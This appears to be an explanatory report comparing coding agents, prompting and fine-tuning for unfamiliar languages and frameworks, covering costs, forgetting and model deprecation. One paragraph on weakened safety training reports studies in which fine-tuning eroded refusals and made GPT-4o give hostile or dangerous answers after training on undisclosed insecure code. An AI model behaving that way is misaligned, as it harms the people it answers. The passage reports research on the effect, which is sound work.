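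More chances to run code did not help every agent. When Sharma and colleagues capped the number of local runs per problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30, Opus 4.6 did better with higher caps in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 gained only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs. Token use didn't explain the differences either. On the first 20 Brainfuck problems, Opus solved more than Sonnet with fewer tokens, because it found a reusable method early, which reduced the tokens it needed for later problems.

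### Writing a program that writes the program

The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, and when the output was wrong they corrected the Python. Sharma and colleagues call this method metaprogramming. Their instructions to the agents did not suggest it.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 bytes. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte program that failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests. It used the same Python code to generate a 27,631-byte program for the next problem, multiplication.

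The longer program was easier to get right because Python did the bookkeeping. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells with a pointer to the current one, and its commands move the pointer by one cell or change a value by one. Anyone writing it by hand has to remember where the pointer is at every step. The generator works like this:

1. The Python code assigns cells to each purpose, such as the digits of the first number, its sign and the carry.
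2. It keeps track of the pointer. If the pointer is at cell 3 and the next value belongs in cell 7, the generator prints four ">" commands. To store a 5 there, it prints "[-]" to clear the cell and then five "+" commands.
3. Larger Python functions combine these pieces to copy a value, compare two values or run some commands only if a cell isn't zero.
4. The agent runs the resulting Brainfuck on test inputs. If an answer is wrong, it fixes the Python function and generates the whole program again.

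Opus also gave each decimal digit its own cell, because a cell can't hold a number above 255. To add 47 and 85, the program adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 4, 8 and 1 to get 13, for a total of 132. This takes thousands of commands in Brainfuck.

The failed program may not have been handwritten either. In a transcript from a session with looser rules, Opus starts the same problem with a generator, and the first program it generates passes only two tests because it overflows and mishandles negative numbers. The successful program is 24,500 bytes long in both accounts.

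The researchers got a better test of the method by banning it. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved when it could write generators in one particular language, and when it couldn't write any.

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

The ban also caused large drops in Befunge-98. The researchers enforced it by removing the agents' access to the command line. This also stopped the agents from writing scripts for other purposes, such as running many tests at once, which may explain some of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems under the ban, compared with two when it worked from documentation without an agent, so running code, keeping files and having several attempts probably helped even without a generator.

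Writing a Python program that generates the code lets the agent work in a language it already knows. This suits Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, because a few dozen lines of Python can cover them all and the agent can test each piece. It would probably help less with Gleam or MoonBit, whose type systems and libraries the generator would also have to handle correctly.

### Giving weaker agents the helper code

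Sharma and colleagues next tested whether weaker agents could use the method. In one version, they added advice to the instructions, based on Opus 4.6's sessions. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, test zero and negative inputs, and repair the generator instead of its output. In the other version, they added the same advice and a folder of helper files, without any solved problems. For Brainfuck, the folder held Python code for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, along with notes that Opus had written. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

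| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Brainfuck: advice | Brainfuck: helper library | Befunge-98: no help | Befunge-98: advice | Befunge-98: helper library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Written advice made almost no difference. With the Brainfuck library, Sonnet solved 64 problems, as many as Opus solved alone, and GPT-5.4 mini solved about ten times as many as before. The researchers conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could follow the idea but couldn't build reliable tools for it. Haiku couldn't use the tools even when given them.

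The library may help less with other tasks, though, because it came from sessions on the same 80 problems, many of which involve reading and printing whole numbers. It is also unclear why GPT-5.4 mini rose from 11 to 64 on Befunge-98, since the helper folder for that language contained only a simulator and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs. Perhaps the simulator was easier to use in automated tests, or its source code made the rules of the language clearer.

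A helper library is a third option beside prompting and fine-tuning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a team can edit it when the language changes and keep it when they switch models. Unlike a manual in the prompt, it gives the model working code to call. A strong, expensive model could write the library once for a cheaper model to use many times. The cheaper model must still be good enough to build on the library, and Haiku's results suggest that some aren't.

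Studies of "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a task, show that the source of the help matters. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 18 to 25 points. Skills that an agent wrote for itself in a separate session lowered them by 8 to 12 points. *Skill∞* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on the same benchmark:

| Skill given to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate |
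|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Improved by an automatic optimiser | 60.7% |

So agents don't reliably write good guidance on the first attempt. Opus's Brainfuck library may have been better because Opus built it in response to real failures and could check each part by running it.

Guidance can also hurt performance when the agent already knows the subject. Yang (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, added 31 public skills for web development to the prompts of four models. Average success fell by 1.3% to 4.2%, and token costs rose by 72% to 394%. For some models, an irrelevant skill of the same length caused most of the same loss, so the extra text itself was distracting. Web development is one of the areas models know best, so a skill there adds little.

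An agent also has to open the library to benefit from it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of trials when the prompt only told it to use the library and write little code. In a comparison of reasoning settings, its pass rate rose from 51.4% at low to 84.5% at high, and the number of library files it read rose from two to 15.

### From toy languages to real frameworks

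The esoteric languages are in some ways an unusually favorable test for the agents. The problems are short exercises, and each language has a free, fast interpreter and a complete public description that fits on a page or two. A company's own language may have patchy documentation, slow tests, or results that only an expert can check. The models may also have seen Brainfuck generators in training, since hobbyists have written them for years. The study didn't include a fine-tuned small model, and Kimi K2.5, the only one of the six models with public weights, came last.

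Working as agents also helped models with Datalog, a less exotic language for querying data with logical rules. In *DatalogBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced exactly the right results on 53.2% of tasks from a prompt and 83.1% as an agent in Codex. Claude Opus 5 went from 64.2% to 86.8% in Claude Code. The agents could check their programs on one example dataset, but about one in eight of the programs that were right on it failed on other datasets.

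Just as Giagnorio and colleagues used new languages, other researchers use new public libraries as stand-ins for companies' private ones. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) does this with two libraries first released in 2024. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing agents with fine-tuned models. It collects software frameworks created since March 2024, along with their documentation, source code and examples, in areas such as reinforcement learning and AI agents. The main task was to write 131 functions from real projects built on those frameworks. The table shows how many functions passed all their tests, averaged over four areas.

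| System | Functions passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, description of the function only | 7.5% |
| Same, with retrieval | 7.4% |
| Same, further pre-trained on the framework material | 6.5% |
| Same, fine-tuned on generated pairs of requests and code | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, description of the function only | 5.2% |
| Same, as an agent in SWE-agent | 4.5% |
| Same, as an agent in OpenHands | 3.6% |
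| Claude Sonnet 4.5, description of the function only | 6.1% |
| Same, as an agent in SWE-agent | 18.5% |
| Same, as an agent in OpenHands | 17.5% |
| Same, as an agent in Claude Code | 34.2% |

Claude Code passed about four times as many functions as the best trained model, but the comparison is unfair because it sets a leading commercial model from 2025 against a 7B model from 2024. When the agents ran on an open 32B model, they did slightly worse than that model alone and often got stuck repeating the same searches, so the agent software helped only the stronger model. Sonnet 4.5 did almost twice as well in Claude Code as in the other two agents, a far larger difference than with esoteric languages.

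The training was probably not the best available either. Jiang and colleagues continued next-word training on an instruct model. The method that worked best for Gleam and MoonBit was to train the base model and add the resulting weight difference to the instruct model. Nobody has compared that method with agents on these frameworks, or put a well-trained small model inside the same agent software.

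The average also depends heavily on a few functions. The scores in one of the four areas, retrieval software, are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests that the area has only eight functions. Claude Code solved five of them, and no model without an agent solved any. Because each area counts equally, those five functions account for nearly half of Claude Code's average.

Even so, 34.2% is low for a tool that could read all the documentation and source code. Jiang and colleagues also asked Claude Code to write a whole project with a reinforcement learning framework. It reproduced the general structure, but parts that looked right on their own didn't fit together, and the code broke rules that became apparent only when the program ran. Better documentation might not fix this. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), improved descriptions of code stopped helping agents once the agents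 could read the code itself. Claude Code also used about 620,000 tokens per function, compared with 1,760 for Sonnet 4.5 without an agent.

Fine-tuning looks better in a study of Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) used a form of LoRA to train Qwen3 8B on 4,633 examples in about 35 minutes on one processor. A large model had written most of the example programs, and Chargeishvili kept only those that ran and passed further checks. On 664 fully specified calculations, with one attempt each, the trained model got 97.7% right. The best general model, the 756B GLM-5.2, got 75.5% with a short guide to Form in its prompt.

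The lead disappeared on material further from the training data. On 41 tasks from a published tutorial, the trained model solved 14.6% and GLM-5.2 solved 22.0%, a difference too small to be reliable with so few tasks. The tests did not include proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, and no model could run its code and try again. Running the code would have exposed many errors, but not all. One of the trained model's programs was supposed to add the powers of x from x to x⁵. It ran without an error message but printed only x⁵, because the loop lacked a statement that Form needs between steps.

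Chargeishvili also tried the trained model inside an agent, on the task of extending an existing set of programs for a particle physics calculation. In one set-up, a general 27B model ran the agent and passed every request for Form code to the trained 8B model. In the other, GLM-5.2 did everything, with the guide to Form in each prompt. The first set-up took fewer steps and used fewer tokens, while GLM-5.2 needed several rounds of repairs to its Form code. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that a team may be able to combine the two approaches by having an agent call a fine-tuned model as a tool.

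## What can fine-tuning damage, and how long does a fine-tuned model last?

Fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at others. Recent tests have found anything from no measurable loss to an average drop of 33 points in general abilities such as following instructions. Fine-tuning can also stop a reasoning model from writing out its reasoning, weaken a model's safety training, or leave it easily damaged by further training. On a hosted service, a fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, every fine-tuned version of them will stop working too.

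### Forgetting general abilities

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so training that improves its answers on the new task can make other answers worse. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. The severity depends on the method, the data and the length of training, according to *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which describes a model trained on technical material from Panasonic. LoRA, for example, tends to preserve more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning but to learn the new task less well. The method alone isn't enough to predict the loss, so the usual check is to run a general test before and after training. A common choice is MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

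Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one of the broader recent studies. Sixteen were popular downloads, eight trained for mathematics and eight for coding. The team trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutrients from an English description. The table shows average scores in per cent. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase.

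| Models and test | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics models, competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics models, following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding models, programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| Coding models, following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding models, questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
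| Nutrition models, replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition models, noticing that an input is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

All three groups improved greatly at their own task, but their general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. For example, a fine-tuned nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to the input "Hello, world!" The nutrition skill carried over partly to meal descriptions in other languages, where fine-tuning reduced the average error from 85.6 to 59.6, still more than three times the error in English (16.4).

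The losses can also vary widely by subject. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics solutions, and then tested it on harder multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The model's score fell by about 12% in engineering and 6% in physics, but by less than 1% in biology and business.

One explanation is that the tokens with the most influence on an update, those to which the model gave a low probability, also do the most to disturb existing abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) shows that the forgetting caused by one step cannot exceed a quantity proportional to

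η · √L

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and L is the loss on that batch of examples. At a constant learning rate, the risk is therefore highest at the start, when the model is furthest from the target answers. The paper's remedy is to make η proportional to 1/√L, so that the limit stays the same throughout. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead reduces the influence of tokens where the model was confident of something different from the training data. Standard fine-tuning on mathematics cost Qwen3 4B 10.7 points on a Chinese language test. The adjusted method preserved more general ability and stayed within a point of the best mathematics score.

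Some studies find little or no loss. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), Abed, Lukic and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA to train Phi-2, a 2.7B model from Microsoft, on 25,000 generated programming tasks with written reasoning. Its HumanEval score rose from 45.7% to 56.1%, while its MMLU score went from 54.4% to 54.1% and its scores on two tests of common sense and language changed by less than half a point. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapted models to German clinical text and found no catastrophic forgetting on general German benchmarks, where scores improved slightly in several cases.

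These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tang and colleagues. Phi-2 is a base model with no instruction training, so it had little of the ability that their models lost. The three general tests are also multiple choice, so a model could pass them while ignoring every request about format or language. Averages can hide damage too. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found cases where the average score on earlier tasks rose while scores on some of those tasks fell.

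Keeping the original model alongside the fine-tuned one avoids much of the problem. In Tang and colleagues' method, the fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. On AIME 2024 this kept 42.5 of the 44.7 points gained by training, and across all the tests it recovered about 94% of the lost general ability. The second model can also be a commercial one. With answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B in its prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash cut its average error on English meals from 17.4 to 14.1, better than either model alone. However, every request needs two model calls.

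### When a reasoning model stops reasoning

Reasoning models put their working in a marked-off block, but most fine-tuning data contains only questions and answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested how training on such data affects four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each model on 2,674 chemistry questions, with target answers that explained the chemistry and then gave the final answer but had no separate reasoning block.

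When training examples lack reasoning, the training software can either put an empty reasoning block before the answer, which is the default for Qwen3, or leave the block out, which is the default for the other three models. The researchers trained every model both ways and tested each version on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python programming.

Besides accuracy, they measured the share of responses with valid reasoning, meaning a complete, non-empty reasoning block that could be separated from the answer. They also calculated accuracy for only those responses. If that accuracy stays high while the share of valid reasoning falls, the model can still reason but does so less often.

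| Qwen3 8B | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid reasoning | School maths: correct | School maths: valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9% | 73.0% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained with an empty block | 54.1% | 0% | 79.5% | 60.2% |
| Trained with no block | 52.3% | 0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Empty block, excluded from the loss | 42.8% | 81.4% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Reasoning written by GPT-5 mini | 50.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

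Chemistry accuracy nearly doubled while valid reasoning disappeared, so a team that tracked only chemistry would see a success. But after training with an empty block, the model's accuracy on school mathematics was about 16 percentage points lower. When it did produce valid reasoning on the mathematics questions, it was right 98.4% of the time, although those may have been the easier ones.

This happens because the markers around an empty block are part of the target text, so the model lowers its loss on every example by learning to close the block immediately. The remedy is loss masking, which leaves those tokens out of the loss calculation. The model still sees empty blocks during training but isn't trained to produce them. Masking needs no extra data, whereas the method in the last row of the table required GPT-5 mini to write reasoning for about 90% of the examples.

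Whether the collapse matters depends on what the model is used for. The masked model scored about 11 points lower on chemistry questions than the collapsed one, which probably still did some reasoning because it had trained on answers that included explanations. A team that needs only that one task may prefer the collapsed model's shorter responses, but masking would be better for a team that also uses the model for other work.

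The remedies did not work for every model. Olmo 3 7B fell from 96.5% to 41.4% on school mathematics after training with no block. It scored 64.8% when the empty block was masked, and 21.1% after training on reasoning from GPT-5 mini, mostly because it stopped partway through its reasoning. Twist and colleagues suspect that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning interacted with the training, but they did not test this. In a single run with the larger Qwen3 14B, both formats again raised chemistry accuracy and rapidly suppressed valid reasoning, and masking prevented that suppression.

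### Weakened safety training

Refusing harmful requests is another behaviour that developers add late in training, and Twist and colleagues note that such behaviours can be fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed that training on ordinary, harmless instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. A handful of deliberately harmful examples weakened their refusals far more. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that were neither requested nor disclosed. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the examples presented the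 flawed code as material for a security class, so what the examples imply about intent seems to matter. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Most business data contains nothing like the flawed code, so the result from Qi and colleagues is more relevant to an ordinary project.

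### Training a fine-tuned model again

A fine-tuned model may need more training later, for example when a company changes its rules. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found that the way a model is first fine-tuned can determine how well it holds up under further training. Developers with few examples usually repeat them, and LIMO was trained on its solutions 15 times. To isolate the effect of repetition, Sheikh used LoRA to train copies of the Qwen3.5 9B base model on correct mathematics solutions the model itself had written. Each copy processed 4,480 solutions, counting repeats. One copy, which Sheikh calls the drilled model, saw 579 solutions about eight times each.

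Sheikh then continued training the same adapters on data unrelated to mathematics. The table shows accuracy on 221 competition problems after the first round and after three alternative second rounds. The last two were deliberately harsh, using only 20 updates but three times the learning rate.

| First round of training | After first round | After 8,544 everyday instructions | After harsh training on instructions | After harsh training on puzzles with bare answers |
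|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each (drilled) | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

After the first round, accuracy did not reveal the difference. The copy in the last row was trained on as few problems as the drilled one and lost no accuracy, so the harm came from repeating the same texts. The low scores are not only due to the model failing to start reasoning, because Sheikh opened the reasoning block for it before measuring them. The drilled model often stopped after a few lines or kept repeating itself.

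Sheikh's explanation follows from the way LoRA works. The correction to a weight matrix is proportional to BA, so small changes ΔA and ΔB alter it by roughly

B·ΔA + ΔB·A

The larger A and B already are, the further an update of the same size moves the model. Repetition had made B about twice as large in the drilled adapter as in the copy that saw each solution once, and later updates moved the drilled adapter's weights about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh guesses that identical texts push the weights in the same direction on every pass, while the pushes from varied texts partly cancel out. This account fits the measurements, but no experiment tested it directly.

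It does suggest the precaution of merging the finished adapter into the model's weights and starting a new one, whose B begins at zero. With this change, the drilled model was not harmed by the everyday instructions and scored 96.2%. The harsh instruction training still reduced it to 86.4%, compared with 95.1% for the copy that had seen each solution once. Mixing some of the first round's solutions into the second round also helped. When they made up 6.25% of each batch, the drilled model scored 91.5% after the harsh instruction training instead of 59.3%.

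The second round of training had suppressed the model's reasoning without erasing it. Five updates on new reasoning examples recovered 98% of the lost performance, and so did twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics.

In the harsh instruction test, the damage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points depending on which set of solutions was repeated. Copies that had seen the solutions only one to three times lost little. The base model already had the mathematical skill tested in these experiments, while most of the projects described earlier taught a model something new. Sheikh also tried teaching a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. Repetition mainly slowed learning (37.9% correct, against 66.3% when the examples varied). In a gentle second round, the model trained on repeated examples lost no more points than the others,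 but a harsh second round erased the skill in every copy.

### How long a fine-tuned model lasts

OpenAI's customers never receive the weights of the models they fine-tune, so OpenAI decides how long those models stay available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it could not start. From 2 July, it was also closed to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

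Existing fine-tuned models keep working until their base models shut down. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the fine-tuning service's last days can use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so no fine-tuned version can last longer than 21 months. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns three months ahead, although its policy now sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models.

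OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't repeat their fine-tuning on it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported that OpenAI would add no new models to the service while winding it down. Customers will have to move their instructions and examples into a prompt or train another provider's model.

OpenAI gave its reason in an email to developers, which both Sawers and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quote. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses need fine-tuning. The point about formats fits the evidence, since teaching a small model to answer in the right form is one of the main things fine-tuning does. The point about cost depends on volume, and doesn't hold for a system as busy as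 Airbnb's.

When Sawers wrote in May 2026, Google still offered hosted fine-tuning for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Models fine-tuned on these services presumably carry the same risk, because the provider also decides when to retire the base model.

Open-weight models avoid this problem. Their users can train them on their own machines or rent a training service, as Sheikh did with Thinking Machines' Tinker. Sheikh also merged the adapters from Tinker into the Qwen weights and ran the result in different software, where it gave nearly identical probabilities. A team that keeps such a copy can keep using it for as long as it has the hardware and software to run it.

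A fine-tuned model can still become outdated. IBM moved its Qiskit models from Granite to Qwen and then to Mistral Small, and had to train again each time. A team can reuse its training examples and tests when it changes models, but it has to retrain the weights.

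## How can one tell which option is better for a given task, and what will it cost?

The reliable way to choose between prompting and fine-tuning is to try both on the same examples from the real task, then compare errors, costs and response times. Published scores are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the models, prompts and test sets that researchers chose. If a fine-tuned small model and a prompted large one are equally accurate, the number of requests determines which is cheaper. Training costs money up front but saves a little on each request, so it pays off only above a certain number of requests, which keeps rising as large models get cheaper.

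### Setting up the test

A team should set aside test examples before it writes a prompt or trains anything. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises researchers to label a sample of their own documents by hand, because public benchmarks often contain errors, may have leaked into models' training data and rarely match the task. It helps if two people label part of the sample separately. If they agree on only 90%, a difference between models scoring 91% and 94% may mostly reflect whose labels each model matches.

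A random split produces test items that closely resemble the training items, which favours a fine-tuned model. The test set therefore needs a second part, scored separately, with cases that the training data doesn't cover, such as the most recent month, a customer left out of training or rare kinds of request. The model trained to write Form code, for example, did far worse on a published tutorial than on tasks like its training data. The team also needs separate examples for trying out prompts and training settings. If it uses the final test items, it will end up choosing whatever happens to suit them.

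The next step is to prompt the strongest model available, even one that is too slow or expensive for daily use. Its score gives a rough idea of what is achievable, and its apparent mistakes often come from wrong labels or unwritten rules. Those rules should go in the prompt. *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy* (Plumb, 2026) describes an internal data assistant that improved this much with the same language model. The assistant already had access to good data. PayPal added the definitions, query patterns and procedures that its analysts use, and stores them separately so that they will still be usable with the next model. The figures are PayPal's own, but a team that had tested only the first version could easily have concluded that it needed to train a model.

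After that, the team prompts the small model as carefully as it prompted the large one. A poor prompt makes fine-tuning look better than it is. Stoltz and colleagues describe a group that could not reproduce the reinforcement learning gains reported in seven papers, because the papers had understated how well the models did before training. They also cite a review in which 60 of 76 papers on solving equations faster with machine learning had understated how well the conventional methods they used for comparison performed.

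The small model is worth fine-tuning only then. Training on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples in turn shows whether the score is still rising, and therefore whether more labelling would help. A newer general model of about the same size is also worth prompting, since one such model, with no quantum training, matched IBM's specialised model on the hard set of Qiskit tasks.

Finally, the team runs every option on the same test items and saves each answer with its cost and response time. It should count empty and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, because a higher token limit might fix some of them.

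### How much a lead on the test means

Suppose the test has 500 items, and model A gets 85% right and model B gets 81%. Because both models answered the same items, the team can sort the results into four groups (all figures invented):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 45 |
| A wrong | 25 | 50 |

The 430 items on which both models were right or both were wrong don't favour either one. The lead comes entirely from the other 70. If b is the number that only A got right, c the number that only B got right and n the total, the lead is

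d = (b − c)/n = (45 − 25)/500 = 0.04

and its standard error, which measures how much the lead would vary from one test set to another, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(70 − 0.8)/500 ≈ 0.0166

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, which puts A's 4-point lead between about 0.7 and 7.3 points. If the models were equally good, the 70 items would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of items would give a wider interval, −0.6 to 8.6, and the team might wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell the models apart.

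The team can reasonably say that A is probably more accurate on items like these, but not that it is 4 points better, since the true lead could be under one point or over seven. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent and that the team compared only two options. Five hundred emails from 20 customers contain less information than 500 emails from 500 customers. If A is the best of ten prompts the team tried on these items, part of its lead is luck. The interval covers only the kinds of item in the test, so the team can't use it to predict what will happen when a new product or policy arrives.

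If B is the cheap fine-tuned model, the team may only need it to be close enough to A. Then the upper end of the interval matters more than the lower. A company that can accept a loss of up to 5 points doesn't yet know whether B qualifies, because B could be 7 points worse.

Small tests often can't confirm even large differences. If one model alone is right on nine of 100 items and the other alone is right on five, the first leads by 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 11.3. At the same rate of disagreement, a team would need about 1,340 items to distinguish a 2-point lead from chance. Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, a consultancy's account of rewriting a prompt for GPT-5-mini, reports a 22% improvement on customer-service tasks. The original prompt succeeded in 55% of 40 runs (20 scenarios, twice each), so that success rate alone is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The rewrite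 may well have helped, but the test is too small to show by how much.

### When training pays for itself

Let F be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, including labelling, training, engineering time and testing. Let c_large and c_small be the costs of one call to the prompted large model and the fine-tuned small one. After N calls, the large model has cost N × c_large and the small one F + N × c_small. The two are equal when

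N = F / (c_large − c_small)

As an invented but plausible example, if fine-tuning has a fixed cost (F) of $20,000, and each call costs $0.004 with the large model (c_large) and $0.0002 with the small one (c_small), the break-even point (N) is about 5.3 million calls. That is roughly ten calls a minute, around the clock, for a year.

The cost of a call depends mostly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. If a provider charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a call with 1,500 tokens in and 500 out would cost the $0.004 assumed here. Reasoning models can raise this cost because they write many more tokens per answer, and long prompts raise it too. Adding 3,600 tokens of rules and examples, about the length of Airbnb's longer prompt, would bring the cost to $0.0076 and lower the break-even point to about 2.7 million calls. The increase may be smaller in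 practice, since many providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next.

The small model's cost per call isn't fixed either, because a company that runs its own model usually rents a processor by the hour, whether or not anyone is using it. At $1 an hour, or $24 a day, a call costs $0.0002 only if the company makes 120,000 calls a day. At ten calls a minute, or 14,400 a day, the company would save about $34 a day by switching from the large model. It would then need about 20 months to recover $20,000, instead of the year that the simple formula gives.

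The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the large model is 4 points more accurate, and so makes one fewer mistake in every 25 answers. If each mistake costs 50 cents to fix, the extra accuracy is worth 2 cents an answer, five times the price of the call. The small model's lower price would outweigh a 4-point gap only if a mistake cost less than about 10 cents. For many tasks, then, the paired comparison matters more than the models' prices.

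*Best of Both Worlds* estimates that the human labelling for Walmart's survey classifier cost about $11,000. Running GPT-3.5 on 10,000 survey responses with no examples in the prompt cost $16, so Walmart would have had to classify almost 7 million responses to recover the cost of labelling alone. Putting 20 responses in each request, with three short, hand-picked examples, cut the GPT-3.5 bill to $4 and raised that number to 27.5 million. Walmart's case for training depended on accuracy, since the trained RoBERTa model had an F1 of 96% and GPT-3.5 never got above 83%.

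### What falling prices do to the calculation

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the large model's cost per call fell 13-fold and the small model's stayed the same, the break-even point in the invented example would rise from 5.3 million calls to about 186 million, or about 350 calls a minute for a year.

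| Invented case, with F = $20,000 | Large model, per call | Small model, per call | Break-even calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $0.004 | $0.0002 | 5.3 million |
| Large model with a longer prompt | $0.0076 | $0.0002 | 2.7 million |
| Large model 13 times cheaper | $0.00031 | $0.0002 | 186 million |
| Both 13 times cheaper | $0.00031 | $0.000015 | 68 million |

The 13-fold figure is based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which Epoch AI compared at different dates (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, for instance, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold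 on games. They fell about 75-fold a year when a score had only just become possible, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Other estimates differ in size but also show prices falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and a 2025 analysis of the WeirdML coding benchmark found that the cost of a given accuracy often fell more than 100-fold over two years. None of these figures comes from a task like sorting emails. Strong models have probably been able to sort emails well for some time, so the slower rate for older levels of performance may be the better guide.

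These price drops come mostly from new models. According to the WeirdML analysis, the price of an existing hosted model usually stays the same, so a company gets the lower price only by switching to a newer or smaller model and rerunning its tests. Switching is easier with a prompt than with a fine-tuned model, because the company would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Prices that keep falling can also mean that training never pays for itself. Suppose the large model's price falls smoothly at 13-fold a year and the company always moves to the cheapest adequate model. After about 14 months the price reaches the small model's $0.0002, and from then on the small model saves nothing. If the company makes R calls a year, its total saving up to that point is

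R × [(c_large − c_small)/ln 13 − c_small × 1.17] ≈ R × $0.00125

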